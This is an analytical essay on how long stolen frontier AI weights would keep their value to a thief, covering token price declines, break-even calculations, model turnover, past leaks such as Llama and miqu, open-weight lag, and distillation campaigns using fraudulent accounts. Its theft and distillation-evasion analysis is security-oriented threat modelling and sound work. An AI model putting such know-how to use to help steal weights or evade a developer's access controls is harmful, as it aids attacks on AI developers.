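*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into price tiers and fits a separate exponential curve to each. Prices halved every 1.10 years for cheap models, which cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Flagships, which cost more than $5, showed almost no steady price trend. The curve explained only 3% of the variation in their prices, which rose and fell as developers introduced expensive reasoning models.

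These half-lives look long because Du tracks price tiers instead of a fixed capability. A model that becomes cheap enough leaves the flagship tier, so the tier's average price can stay high even as every model in it gets cheaper. Du's middle-tier example shows the difference. The price falls from $30 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $2 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, a half-life of about six months, although Du also lists GPT-4 as a flagship.

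Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark with the best model available had stayed level or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Zhang and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token on OpenRouter fell by only 17% a year. A firm that always wants the best model can therefore expect its fees to stay high. But a stolen model saves those fees only while it is the best, and after that the relevant comparison is with cheaper models of the same quality.

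The stolen model's own list price is also a poor guide to its value. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weekly observations, and when the price of a heavily used model changed, it rose as often as it fell. The price of a given capability fell because new models entered the market, while the old ones stayed at their original prices and lost customers. If a stolen model is still listed at $10 per million tokens a year later, but an equally good model costs $1, the thief saves at most $1 per million tokens by using the stolen one.

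### Prices in the second half of 2026

Developers cut the prices of some existing models sharply in 2026. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then lowered these prices to $0.20 and $1.20 on 30 July (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Without the cut, Luna would have compared unfavorably with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. The cut probably accounts for a factor of five in Roodman and Bye's 725-fold example, since the dates and the cost they give fit the lower price.

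Prices of leading models fell by less. OpenAI launched its larger model GPT-5.6 Sol in June at $5 and $30, the same price as its predecessor, and cut the price by more than 20% in August, as Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026) reported. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 5 in July. By late October, its newer Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20, according to CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026).

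overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the price of 374 paid models every day that month and found that 83% never changed. There were 129 cuts and 123 rises, and half of these changes returned a model to a price it had had in the previous 30 days. Yet the average price of the tokens that customers bought fell by 39% between October and November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). If both figures are representative, the most likely explanation is that customers moved to cheaper models. Neither figure holds capability fixed, so neither can be converted into an annual factor like those above.

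### What the thief still has to pay

Prices fall for several reasons, and the ones that also make the stolen model cheaper to run hurt the thief less.

Cheaper hardware helps both sides. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing performance drops by 30% a year. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, which is consistent with a similar rate. The thief benefits only by renting or buying the newer chips, and rents can rise. EconoTimes reports that they rose in November 2026, the same month that the price customers paid per token fell.

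Better serving software also helps the thief, because it works on old models as well as new ones. Much of it reuses earlier calculations or groups many requests together. Its benefits can be large. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that chips' speed at running models can improve much more than their raw computing speed suggests. But a thief with few requests gains little from grouping them.

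Better small models lower the market price without making the stolen model cheaper to run. Du cites a DeepSeek design that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the computation that using all of them would take. A thief can't convert a stolen model to such a design without retraining it. The thief could use the stolen model to train a smaller one, but that takes skill and more computing, and the result may be worse than a free model of the same size.

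Price cuts that come from thinner profit margins do not help the thief. When a developer halves its margin, customers pay less, but the model costs the same to run.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. Because any company can host an open-weight model, they assumed competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. The cost of reaching a given score with open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year, compared with 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold for all models on the science and mathematics tests. The difference partly reflects shrinking margins on closed models. Dividing 4.6 by the 1.4-fold annual improvement in hardware leaves about a threefold annual improvement from better algorithms.

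A thief can benefit from only part of even that threefold gain, because it combines smaller models with better serving software. In an earlier analysis of the same question, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked separately at how many weights a model needs for a given score and how much each weight costs to run. Among high-quality models, the cost per weight had fallen relatively little, so much of the progress seems to have come from smaller models, which don't make an old stolen model cheaper to run.

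The same limit applies to the heavy computation per answer that Ord describes, which he expects to be a lasting cost. Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that such costs can be significant at first but don't last, because the price of reaching any given capability falls quickly. That reply is persuasive for customers, who can switch to a newer model, but a thief who keeps running the same file must keep paying for most of the extra computation.

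### When the saving ends

Let p be the market price, on the day of the theft, of answers as good as the stolen model's. Let c be the thief's own cost of producing them, which is fixed for now, and let the market price fall by a factor of F each year. After t years the price is p/F^t. It equals the thief's cost when F^t = p/c, so the saving ends after

t = ln(p/c) / ln F years

Suppose the market price of a stolen model's level of capability starts at five times what it costs the thief to run the model. If that price falls tenfold a year, running the stolen model stops saving the thief money after 8.4 months. This takes 12 months if the price falls fivefold a year, and 17.6 months if it falls threefold. After that, paying for a service is cheaper.

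The ratio of five is realistic for at least one model. If Luna's price after the cut covers OpenAI's running costs, its launch price was at least five times those costs. A thief who copied Luna on the day it was announced, and whose running costs equaled the new price, would have stopped saving money after 34 days, when the price was cut. The formula describes an average price decline, and a single cut can end the saving much earlier.

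No developer publishes the running cost of a current leading model. One rough estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 starts from its list price, which averages $8 per million tokens at three input tokens for every output token. In the 2025 figures that Sevilla and colleagues collected, OpenAI spent 34% of its revenue on serving paying users. If the same share applied to Opus 5.5, it would cost about $2.75 per million tokens to run, and the ratio of price to running cost (p/c) would be 2.9. The share may well be different for another company and another year.

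The other way, used by Gundlach and colleagues, is to treat the price of a hosted open-weight model as its running cost. Kimi K3's prices of $3 and $15 average $6, which would make p/c only 1.3. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the developers of open-weight models often charge much more than the cheapest hosts. Also, nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Opus 5.5 is larger or smaller than Kimi K3.

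| Annual fall in market price | Price five times the running cost | Opus 5.5, cost from OpenAI's 2025 ratio | Opus 5.5, cost from Kimi K3's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 17.6 months | 11.7 months | 3.1 months |
| 5-fold | 12.0 months | 8.0 months | 2.1 months |
| 10-fold | 8.4 months | 5.6 months | 1.5 months |
| 13-fold | 7.5 months | 5.0 months | 1.3 months |
| 75-fold | 4.5 months | 3.0 months | 0.8 months |

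The lower rows are the better guide for a model stolen at the frontier, since Roodman and Bye found that when a level of performance is new, its price falls about 75-fold a year, or 66% a quarter. The rate then slows. If it slowed steadily to 32% a quarter over two years, a thief who could at first charge five times the running cost would have no margin left after 4.8 months. In AISI's comparison of hacking costs, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5, which suggests that prices for some uses can fall even faster in the first few months.

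The saving lasts longer if the thief's costs also fall. If they drop by a factor of G each year, ln F in the formula becomes ln F − ln G. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year and the market price falling tenfold, the thief who started with a ratio of five would break even after 9.9 months instead of 8.4. If the market price fell only fivefold, the thief would break even after 15.4 months instead of 12. These figures assume that the thief can keep moving to better chips at no extra expense.

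Higher costs are a bigger risk, because few thieves could keep their chips as busy as a large provider does. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio, someone whose cost per token was three times the developer's would save nothing even on the first day. Some services may be too cheap for anyone to undercut. After DeepSeek cut V4 Pro's price by 75% in May, an unnamed industry insider said the company's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity alone, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). One such remark in a state-run newspaper is weak evidence, but if it is right, a thief who also had to pay for chips could not match that price.

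The total saving is smaller than the break-even date suggests, because the monthly saving shrinks to zero by then. Assuming OpenAI's 2025 ratio and a tenfold annual fall in prices, a firm that would otherwise spend $1 million a month on Opus 5.5 saves about $660,000 a month at first and about $1.5 million in total over 5.6 months. If it needs two months to get the model running, the total drops to about $530,000. The firm would have to pay for the theft and the engineering work out of that sum.

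## How soon older, leaked and released models are replaced

The break-even dates above assume that a firm leaves a model as soon as an equally good one costs less. In practice, some customers switch within days of a release, while others keep paying for an old or expensive model long after a cheaper one has matched its test scores. Their choices are useful evidence because they reflect qualities that benchmarks miss, but they also reflect things a thief doesn't get with the weights, such as the developer's reputation and technical support.

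### How long a leading model stays popular

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks the use of hundreds of models on OpenRouter and checks many of its findings against records from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service whose customers are probably larger and more established. The most used model typically kept first place for only a few months. In December 2025, the top ten models handled about 60% of OpenRouter's tokens. The same ten had handled about 20% four months earlier, and in February none of them had been released. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report the same frequent turnover in a 2026 journal article with the same main title, which uses only the OpenRouter data.

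Older models lost their users quickly. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 were among the most used models in early and mid-2025 but had negligible shares by December. The most used model among programmers changed from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 and then to Claude 4, each time immediately after the new model's release. People who used AI for trivia and marketing switched more slowly, and many had still not moved to the latest version of their favourite model.

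The turnover continued in 2026. Grok 4.1 Fast led the market in the first week of December 2025 with 12% of all tokens, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). A year later it was no longer in the top ten of OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was first. Tencent's Hy4 flash, which had entered the rankings within the previous thirty days, lost 65% of its weekly use in one week. A drop that sudden may be due more to the end of a promotion than to a better rival.

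Other records suggest that models lose half of their users in about six to sixteen weeks. The twelve-week half-life that Zhang and colleagues found for frontier models' share of revenue falls within that range. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports a six-week half-life among customers of Vercel, whose AI Gateway passes developers' requests to many models. Most of Vercel's traffic ran on models less than two months old. Tunguz, in an investor's blog post titled *The AI Colander*, reports that software companies keep roughly 90% of their customers through the first five months, while an AI model keeps at most about 40%, and some keep less than 10%. If customers leave at a steady rate, keeping 40% after five months means a half-life of 16 weeks, and keeping 8% means six weeks.

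These half-lives are shorter than most of the lags between closed and open-weight models, which run from about four to eight months. One likely reason is that customers can switch to a newer closed model as soon as it goes on sale, and by Tunguz's count the average frontier model leads for only 41 days. A thief who can't switch would probably find a stolen model useful for longer than these sales records suggest.

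### Successors mostly replace their own predecessors

When a new version of Claude comes out, most of its early users seem to come from the previous version. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked at daily use on OpenRouter around three releases in early 2025. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, but use of competing models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek's did not obviously change. Two new Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained users quickly without visibly taking them from any other model. In all three cases, use of the new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks.

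Three releases are a small sample, and a before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else happens in the same week, such as a large app joining OpenRouter. The Gemini 2.5 Pro result is the weakest, because the available version was free and Google limited how much each developer could use it. But Demirer and colleagues later found the same pattern across Anthropic's Sonnet models. There are also signs of it in late 2026, when use of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell by 37% in thirty days while use of what appears to be an October update of the same model rose by 141%.

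A model's market share can also fall without any users leaving it. When Grok Code Fast 1 came out in August 2025, Google's and Anthropic's shares of OpenRouter's tokens dropped, but Demirer and colleagues saw no immediate fall in the use of other models. The market had grown, and most of the growth went to the new model. Half-lives based on market share therefore exaggerate how fast customers stop using a model.

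Some customers stay with older models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where Fradkin presented these results, calls it surprising how often they do, since switching models on OpenRouter takes almost no effort. It suggests that testing a new model may be expensive, that customers may have built their software around the old one, or that the old one may suit them better.

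The Azure records also suggest that firms prefer to settle on one model. In any given month, more than half of the firms used only one. The share using several rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still used a single model for over 90% of their work. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms were mainly experimenting. By contrast, Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* finds that high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average and that customers of open-weight models are not loyal to particular developers.

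If an old model's lost sales go mostly to its successor, its sales are a poor guide to how long a stolen copy would stay ahead of free models. Suppose a gang had stolen Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have cut Anthropic's sales of the older model within weeks, but it would have given the gang a better alternative only if the gang could get an account to use the new model.

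A thief would have trouble selling access to an old model. Its remaining customers already have accounts with the developer and software that works with its service, so they have little reason to move to an anonymous seller, even one with the same weights.

### What equal test scores leave out

In 2025, closed models kept a price premium over open-weight models that matched their benchmark scores, so those scores don't capture everything that customers value. Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models, holding constant their scores on the Artificial Analysis index, their developers, their ages and several other features. Open-weight models cost about 86.5% less than comparable closed models (a difference of 2.00 in the natural logarithm of price). With other sets of controls, the discount ranged from 85% to 91%.

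Despite this discount, open-weight models handled only about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025. Their share reached 45% in August and returned to 25% in December. According to the paper's introduction, the share stayed below 30% throughout, which conflicts with the August figure. Either way, customers bought most of their tokens from closed models, at roughly seven times the price of open-weight models with the same scores.

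Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations. The index may miss real differences in ability, or customers may value open-weight models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer support. Fradkin found a similar puzzle among closed models. In spring 2025, customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding test, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, or popular coding tools may have worked better with it.

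A stolen model's value to a thief depends a lot on which explanation is right. If closed models have abilities that tests don't measure, the thief gets those abilities with the weights, and the stolen model would remain better than a free one with the same score. The thief doesn't get any advantage that comes from the developer's brand, privacy guarantees or support.

Part of the premium is for service. Many companies host the same open-weight models at widely different prices, with the standard deviation sometimes larger than the average price. Faster hosts tend to charge more, but Demirer and colleagues found no clear link between price and other measures of quality. Since the weights are identical, the price differences must come from the service or from customers who don't shop around.

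There is also good evidence that public benchmarks miss some differences in ability. Open-weight models have tended to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Kimi K3 was much further behind at building exploits than in its general scores. A stolen closed model would therefore probably keep some of its advantage after a free model matched its scores, but less than the price gap suggests.

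Many uses don't need a frontier model. In December 2025, the best model scored above 0.7 on the version of the index that Demirer and colleagues used, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science and 0.32 for translation. Someone who stole the best model to translate documents would have gained very little, even on the first day.

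### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. But customers still spent nearly three quarters of their money on closed models. If both figures apply to the same period, customers paid about ten times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

Vercel's customers moved in the same direction. The June figures are from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), the July figures from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*, and the August figures from Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). The last column in the table is the ratio of closed models' average price per token to that of open-weight models, as implied by the two shares.

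| Platform and date | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Implied price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, December 2025 | 31% | Not given | |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | About 10 or more |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% | About 6 |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | Not given | |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 78% | Just over 25% | About 10 |

These ratios aren't adjusted for differences in ability, so they aren't directly comparable with the 90% discount of 2025. Customers probably send their harder and more valuable work to closed models. In June, Anthropic alone accounted for 61% of Vercel's spending but 32% of its tokens.

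Token counts also exaggerate how much work has moved to open-weight models. Much of the growth comes from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish a task and resend their earlier work at each step. In November, agents' accounts sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens. Most of an agent's tokens are text it sends to the model, and hosts can store the repeated parts and charge less for them. On average, an ordinary input token costs nearly eight times as much as a stored one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a stored one.

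Customers can quickly adopt a free substitute that meets their needs. GLM-5.2 was among the most used models on Vercel's gateway two weeks after its release. DeepSeek went from under 1% of the gateway's tokens in April to second place in July, behind only Anthropic. In personal assistants, Google lost more than half its share in one month, mostly to DeepSeek. A stolen model would probably lose its value quickly in such uses, which need many tokens and for which a free model is good enough. It would keep its value longer in work for which customers still pay Anthropic's prices.

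These figures don't cover the whole market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls the available measures of open-weight use "incredibly imprecise". He reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day in early November just for models that its customers had customised. That is more than 280 trillion a week, compared with the 250 trillion that OpenRouter processed for all models in the last full week of the month. The figures also leave out people who run open-weight models on their own computers, the users whose situation is most like a thief's.

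### How long scientists keep using a model

Scientists use models for much longer than OpenRouter's customers do. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) traced the use of 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them. An AI classifier identified about 22,500 papers that used a model in their research rather than only mentioning it.

Trišović measured each model's time to peak, which is the time from release until use is highest, and its lifespan, which is how long use stays above half of that peak. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after 4.0 years, compared with 3.4 years for models from 2020, 2.9 for 2021, 2.0 for 2022 and 1.5 for 2023. With each later year of release, time to peak fell by 27% and lifespan by 23%. At that rate, the lifespan of newly released models halves about every two years and eight months.

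The data stop at the end of 2025, which could make recent models look short-lived because Trišović has to leave out any model whose use is still rising. To test for this bias, Trišović repeated the analysis using only models that had been available for longer. The trend became only slightly weaker, so most of the decline is probably real.

Publishing delays explain part of the difference between scientists and other users, since a paper often appears many months after its authors chose a model. Scientists may also stay with an old model because switching halfway through a study makes the results hard to compare. Trišović found that, after accounting for release year, whether a model's weights were open made little difference to its lifespan. But developers can withdraw a closed model at any time, while open weights remain usable as long as someone keeps a copy.

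A stolen copy also remains usable after the developer withdraws the original, so a thief could build a system around it for a routine job, such as sorting intercepted messages, and run it for years. This would not prove that the stolen model still gave the thief an advantage, because once a free model could sort the messages equally well, the only benefit of keeping the stolen one would be avoiding the trouble of switching.

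### What a developer earns before a model is replaced

Developers have only a few months to earn back what they spend on a flagship model. In a revised estimate, Sevilla and colleagues calculate that OpenAI made around $2 billion in gross profit from all its products during GPT-5's four months as flagship, on revenue of about $6 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, which would have taken ten months to recover at $500 million a month.

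Keeping GPT-5 on sale for longer might not have been enough. Suppose its gross profit had stayed at $500 million a month until December and then halved every twelve weeks, like the market shares that Zhang and colleagues measured. Later sales would have added about $2 billion in gross profit, for a total of $4 billion. This ignores market growth, which could have made up the difference.

The estimate is also rough because it's unclear exactly which research belongs to GPT-5, and some of it will have helped with later models. Salaries, marketing and administration cost roughly another $1.7 billion, which left OpenAI close to breaking even before counting research costs. Sevilla and colleagues also think that models can stay relevant for longer than GPT-5 did, and that contracts with large companies are becoming harder for rivals to take.

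A thief doesn't pay for the research, so a model that loses money for its developer could still be profitable to steal. But without OpenAI's customers, the thief would probably earn far less than $2 billion from it.

### Models that leaked

Leaks resemble theft more than sales do, because people who download a leaked file don't get the developer's brand, support or later improvements. No theft of a frontier model's weights seems to have become public by December 2026. The best-known leaks involved an image generator in 2022 and two language models, in 2023 and 2024. None of these models led its field overall.

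NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and pictures, launched the image generator on 3 October 2022. The model specialised in Japanese-style cartoons. Three days later, intruders broke into the company's code repositories, and the model was soon circulating on file-sharing networks. Hobbyists had it running in a popular free program within days. Existing software needed few changes because NovelAI had built the model by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights were already public.

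The leaked model kept its value for an unusually long time. By November, hobbyists were sharing a model called Anything V3, which was widely believed to descend from it, and over the next year they mixed the leaked weights into many others. The best free substitutes were therefore partly copies of the leaked model. It is harder to say when an independent model overtook it, but a reasonable candidate is Animagine XL 3.0, which was built on a newer version of Stable Diffusion and released in January 2024, about fifteen months after the leak. It probably took this long because few organisations were competing to make the best cartoon generator.

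Meta's Llama lasted a much shorter time. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. A week later, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published free software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Llama was already behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 when it leaked, and GPT-4 came out eleven days later.

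Free alternatives soon appeared. In early May, MosaicML released MPT-7B, which it said matched the smallest Llama. At the end of May, Falcon-40B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, overtook the largest Llama on a public leaderboard, although the leaderboard had scored Llama too low on one test. The clearest replacement was Meta's own Llama 2, which came out on 18 July, four and a half months after the leak, with a licence that allowed most commercial use.

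People kept using the original Llama for longer than that. In Trišović's data, scientific use of models released in 2023 peaked after about a year and a half. Many of the scientists who used Llama had Meta's permission, so their papers can't show how long people used the leaked copies.

The third model, known as miqu, appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in late January 2024. A few days later, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. The leaked file was compressed by storing each weight less precisely, so it may have performed slightly worse than the original.

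Free models may have matched miqu before it leaked. Alibaba's Qwen-72B, which had been free since November 2023, scored about 77% on a common test of general knowledge. Mistral reported about 75% for Mistral Medium, the product that miqu most resembled. Many hobbyists still preferred miqu, another sign that test scores don't measure some things users care about. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, less than three months after the leak, and by most accounts it was better than miqu. Versions of miqu that hobbyists had adapted for writing fiction remained popular for months after that, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

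| Leaked model | Leaked | Clear free replacement | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image generator | October 2022 | Animagine XL 3.0, January 2024 | About 15 |
| Llama | March 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 4.5 |
| miqu | January 2024 | Llama 3, April 2024 | Under 3 |

The time it took to replace the two language models, Llama and miqu, is consistent with the lags measured with benchmarks, but three cases are too few to establish a trend. These two may also understate how long a stolen frontier model would keep its value, because free models were closer to matching them than they would be to matching the best closed model.

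The leaks also differ from a theft because anyone could download the models. A leaked model became a free substitute for everyone, so it gave nobody a lasting advantage over other users. A thief who kept a stolen model secret would have it alone, but would miss the free help that made the leaked models easier to run and sometimes better, such as Gerganov's software and the hobbyists' adaptations.

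### Flagships that developers gave away

Some developers publish the weights of their old flagship models, usually when those models are no longer competitive. Elon Musk's xAI announced Grok-1 in November 2023 and released its weights four and a half months later, on 17 March 2024. By then, Qwen-72B had been free to download for more than three months and scored higher than Grok-1 on general knowledge, though lower on programming. Hobbyists had little reason to switch to Grok-1, which was also too large for most of them to run, with 314 billion weights compared with Qwen's 72 billion.

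xAI waited longer with Grok-2, which it launched in August 2024 and gave away in August 2025. DeepSeek V3, a free model from December 2024, had already scored slightly higher on tests of general knowledge and graduate-level science. Someone who had stolen Grok-2 at launch would therefore have been ahead of free models for about four and a half months by those scores. Someone who waited for xAI to publish the weights would have got a model that had been outdated for eight months.

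The date when a developer gives away a model's weights is at best a late sign that the weights have lost their commercial value. Developers also have other reasons for their timing. For example, Musk announced the release of Grok-1 less than two weeks after suing OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its promise to share its technology.

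## Why the lag is a few months and whether it will stay so

These past lags are a guide to how quickly the next stolen model will lose its value only if their causes persist. Open-weight models will probably stay about three to eight months behind for at least another year. But each month of lag may come to mean a bigger difference in ability, which would make a stolen model more valuable even if its lead lasted no longer than it does now.

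### Catching up with a tenth of the computing power

The lag is surprisingly short, given that the developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the companies they follow. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Followers benefit from improvements in training efficiency. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developers need about six times less computation each year to reach the same capability. A developer that can afford only 1/N of the computation behind a frontier model could therefore match it, through efficiency alone, after

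t = ln N / ln 6 years

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many. By the formula, a model trained with an eleventh of the compute should need 16 months to catch up. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, just below GPT-5's 150.0. Efficiency should have improved only about 2.3-fold in that time, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. The true factor could be smaller, because the estimate of GPT-5's training compute is speculative and tuning for public tests may have raised Kimi K2.5's score.

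A forum post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls much faster than the usual efficiency estimates suggest. With 60 in place of 6, the formula gives a lag of seven months instead of 16, which is close to the actual lag. Commenters dispute the size of the effect, but it makes sense that catching up is easier than leading, because a follower can copy methods that already work and train on the leader's outputs.

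### Copying methods and hiring people

Developers often reproduce a breakthrough within months of learning that it is possible. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several rivals built their own within months, some with several times less computation. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic needed about two weeks. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information about how it worked.

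Cloutier and colleagues think the gap widens and narrows in cycles because a closed developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. If so, a model stolen at the start of a cycle would stay ahead for longer than one stolen near the end.

Copying takes time even when the follower knows exactly what to do, because a new training run might last three months. Some open-weight models arrive sooner than that. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 just 64 days after that model's release. Moonshot had almost certainly begun at least the first stage of Kimi's training before it could see Claude Fable 5.1.

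Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing, because closed developers can learn from DeepSeek too. They read the papers it publishes, and they can hire its researchers. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more computation on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy what worked elsewhere.

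Some of the progress at the frontier may also come from unpublished methods. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. This is well below Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold a year, though Patel and Han's experiments were small and covered only the first stage of training.

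Closed developers now guard their methods carefully. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is missing most of the evidence that the outside assessors found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

### How much distillation shortens the lag

Distillation favours followers more clearly than copying does, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). The table converts their exchanges with Claude into tokens at 10,000 per exchange, a rough figure that Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

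| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distil its own R1 into smaller models. MiniMax collected over 30 times that amount, while DeepSeek collected less than half that amount. DeepSeek may have had other sources. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs.

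Distillation can begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says its Chinese rivals' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with these companies and uses the argument to support restrictions on selling them chips. Epoch AI gives a more modest estimate, tentatively guessing that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar capability with several times less computation, but not ten times less.

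The evidence for either view is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. The savings also vary by subject. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into other models, the saving was several-fold on graduate-level science questions and over a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Small models retain much less of the original's ability than large ones. R1 scored 71.5% on the science questions, while its distilled copies scored 62.1% with 32 billion weights and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distillation can't fully replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, so followers still have to build that part of the training themselves.

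Epoch AI's guess is consistent with the unexplained factor of five for Kimi K2.5. If distillation accounted for the whole factor, Moonshot would have needed about 16 months to match GPT-5 without distilling, instead of six. Distillation probably saved less time than that, since copied methods and tuning for tests must explain some of the factor.

Closed developers could lengthen the lag by making distillation harder. Anthropic is trying to detect it, checking some kinds of accounts more strictly, and looking for ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training material. But one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and such networks replace accounts as fast as Anthropic closes them. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. These efforts had not visibly slowed Moonshot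 by then.

A surer method would be to keep the strongest models private or sell them only to selected customers. The developer would lose revenue, but a stolen copy of such a model would probably stay ahead for longer because followers would have no outputs to learn from.

### Who publishes the weights

The lag that matters to a thief also depends on some developer choosing to release a good model's weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists eleven key open-weight releases between December 2024 and August 2026. Ten came from Chinese developers, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss.

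Developers often change their policy on releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but by early 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed and then eventually offer open versions. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024. Baidu moved toward releasing weights after DeepSeek released R1, and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

A short delay, such as the two weeks for which Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, makes little difference to a thief. It would matter much more if the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights altogether. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Without the Chinese models, the lag would have been about six months instead of three, unless a European model such as Mistral Large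 4 was better than Ergo. For now, the new American and European models do more to stop the lag from growing than to shorten it.

Governments could also restrict open-weight models. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A law against using Chinese models would have affected companies much more than criminals, who could still download them. To keep a stolen model valuable to criminals for longer, a government would have to stop developers from publishing weights or slow their progress. American export controls on chips are meant to slow Chinese developers, but Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

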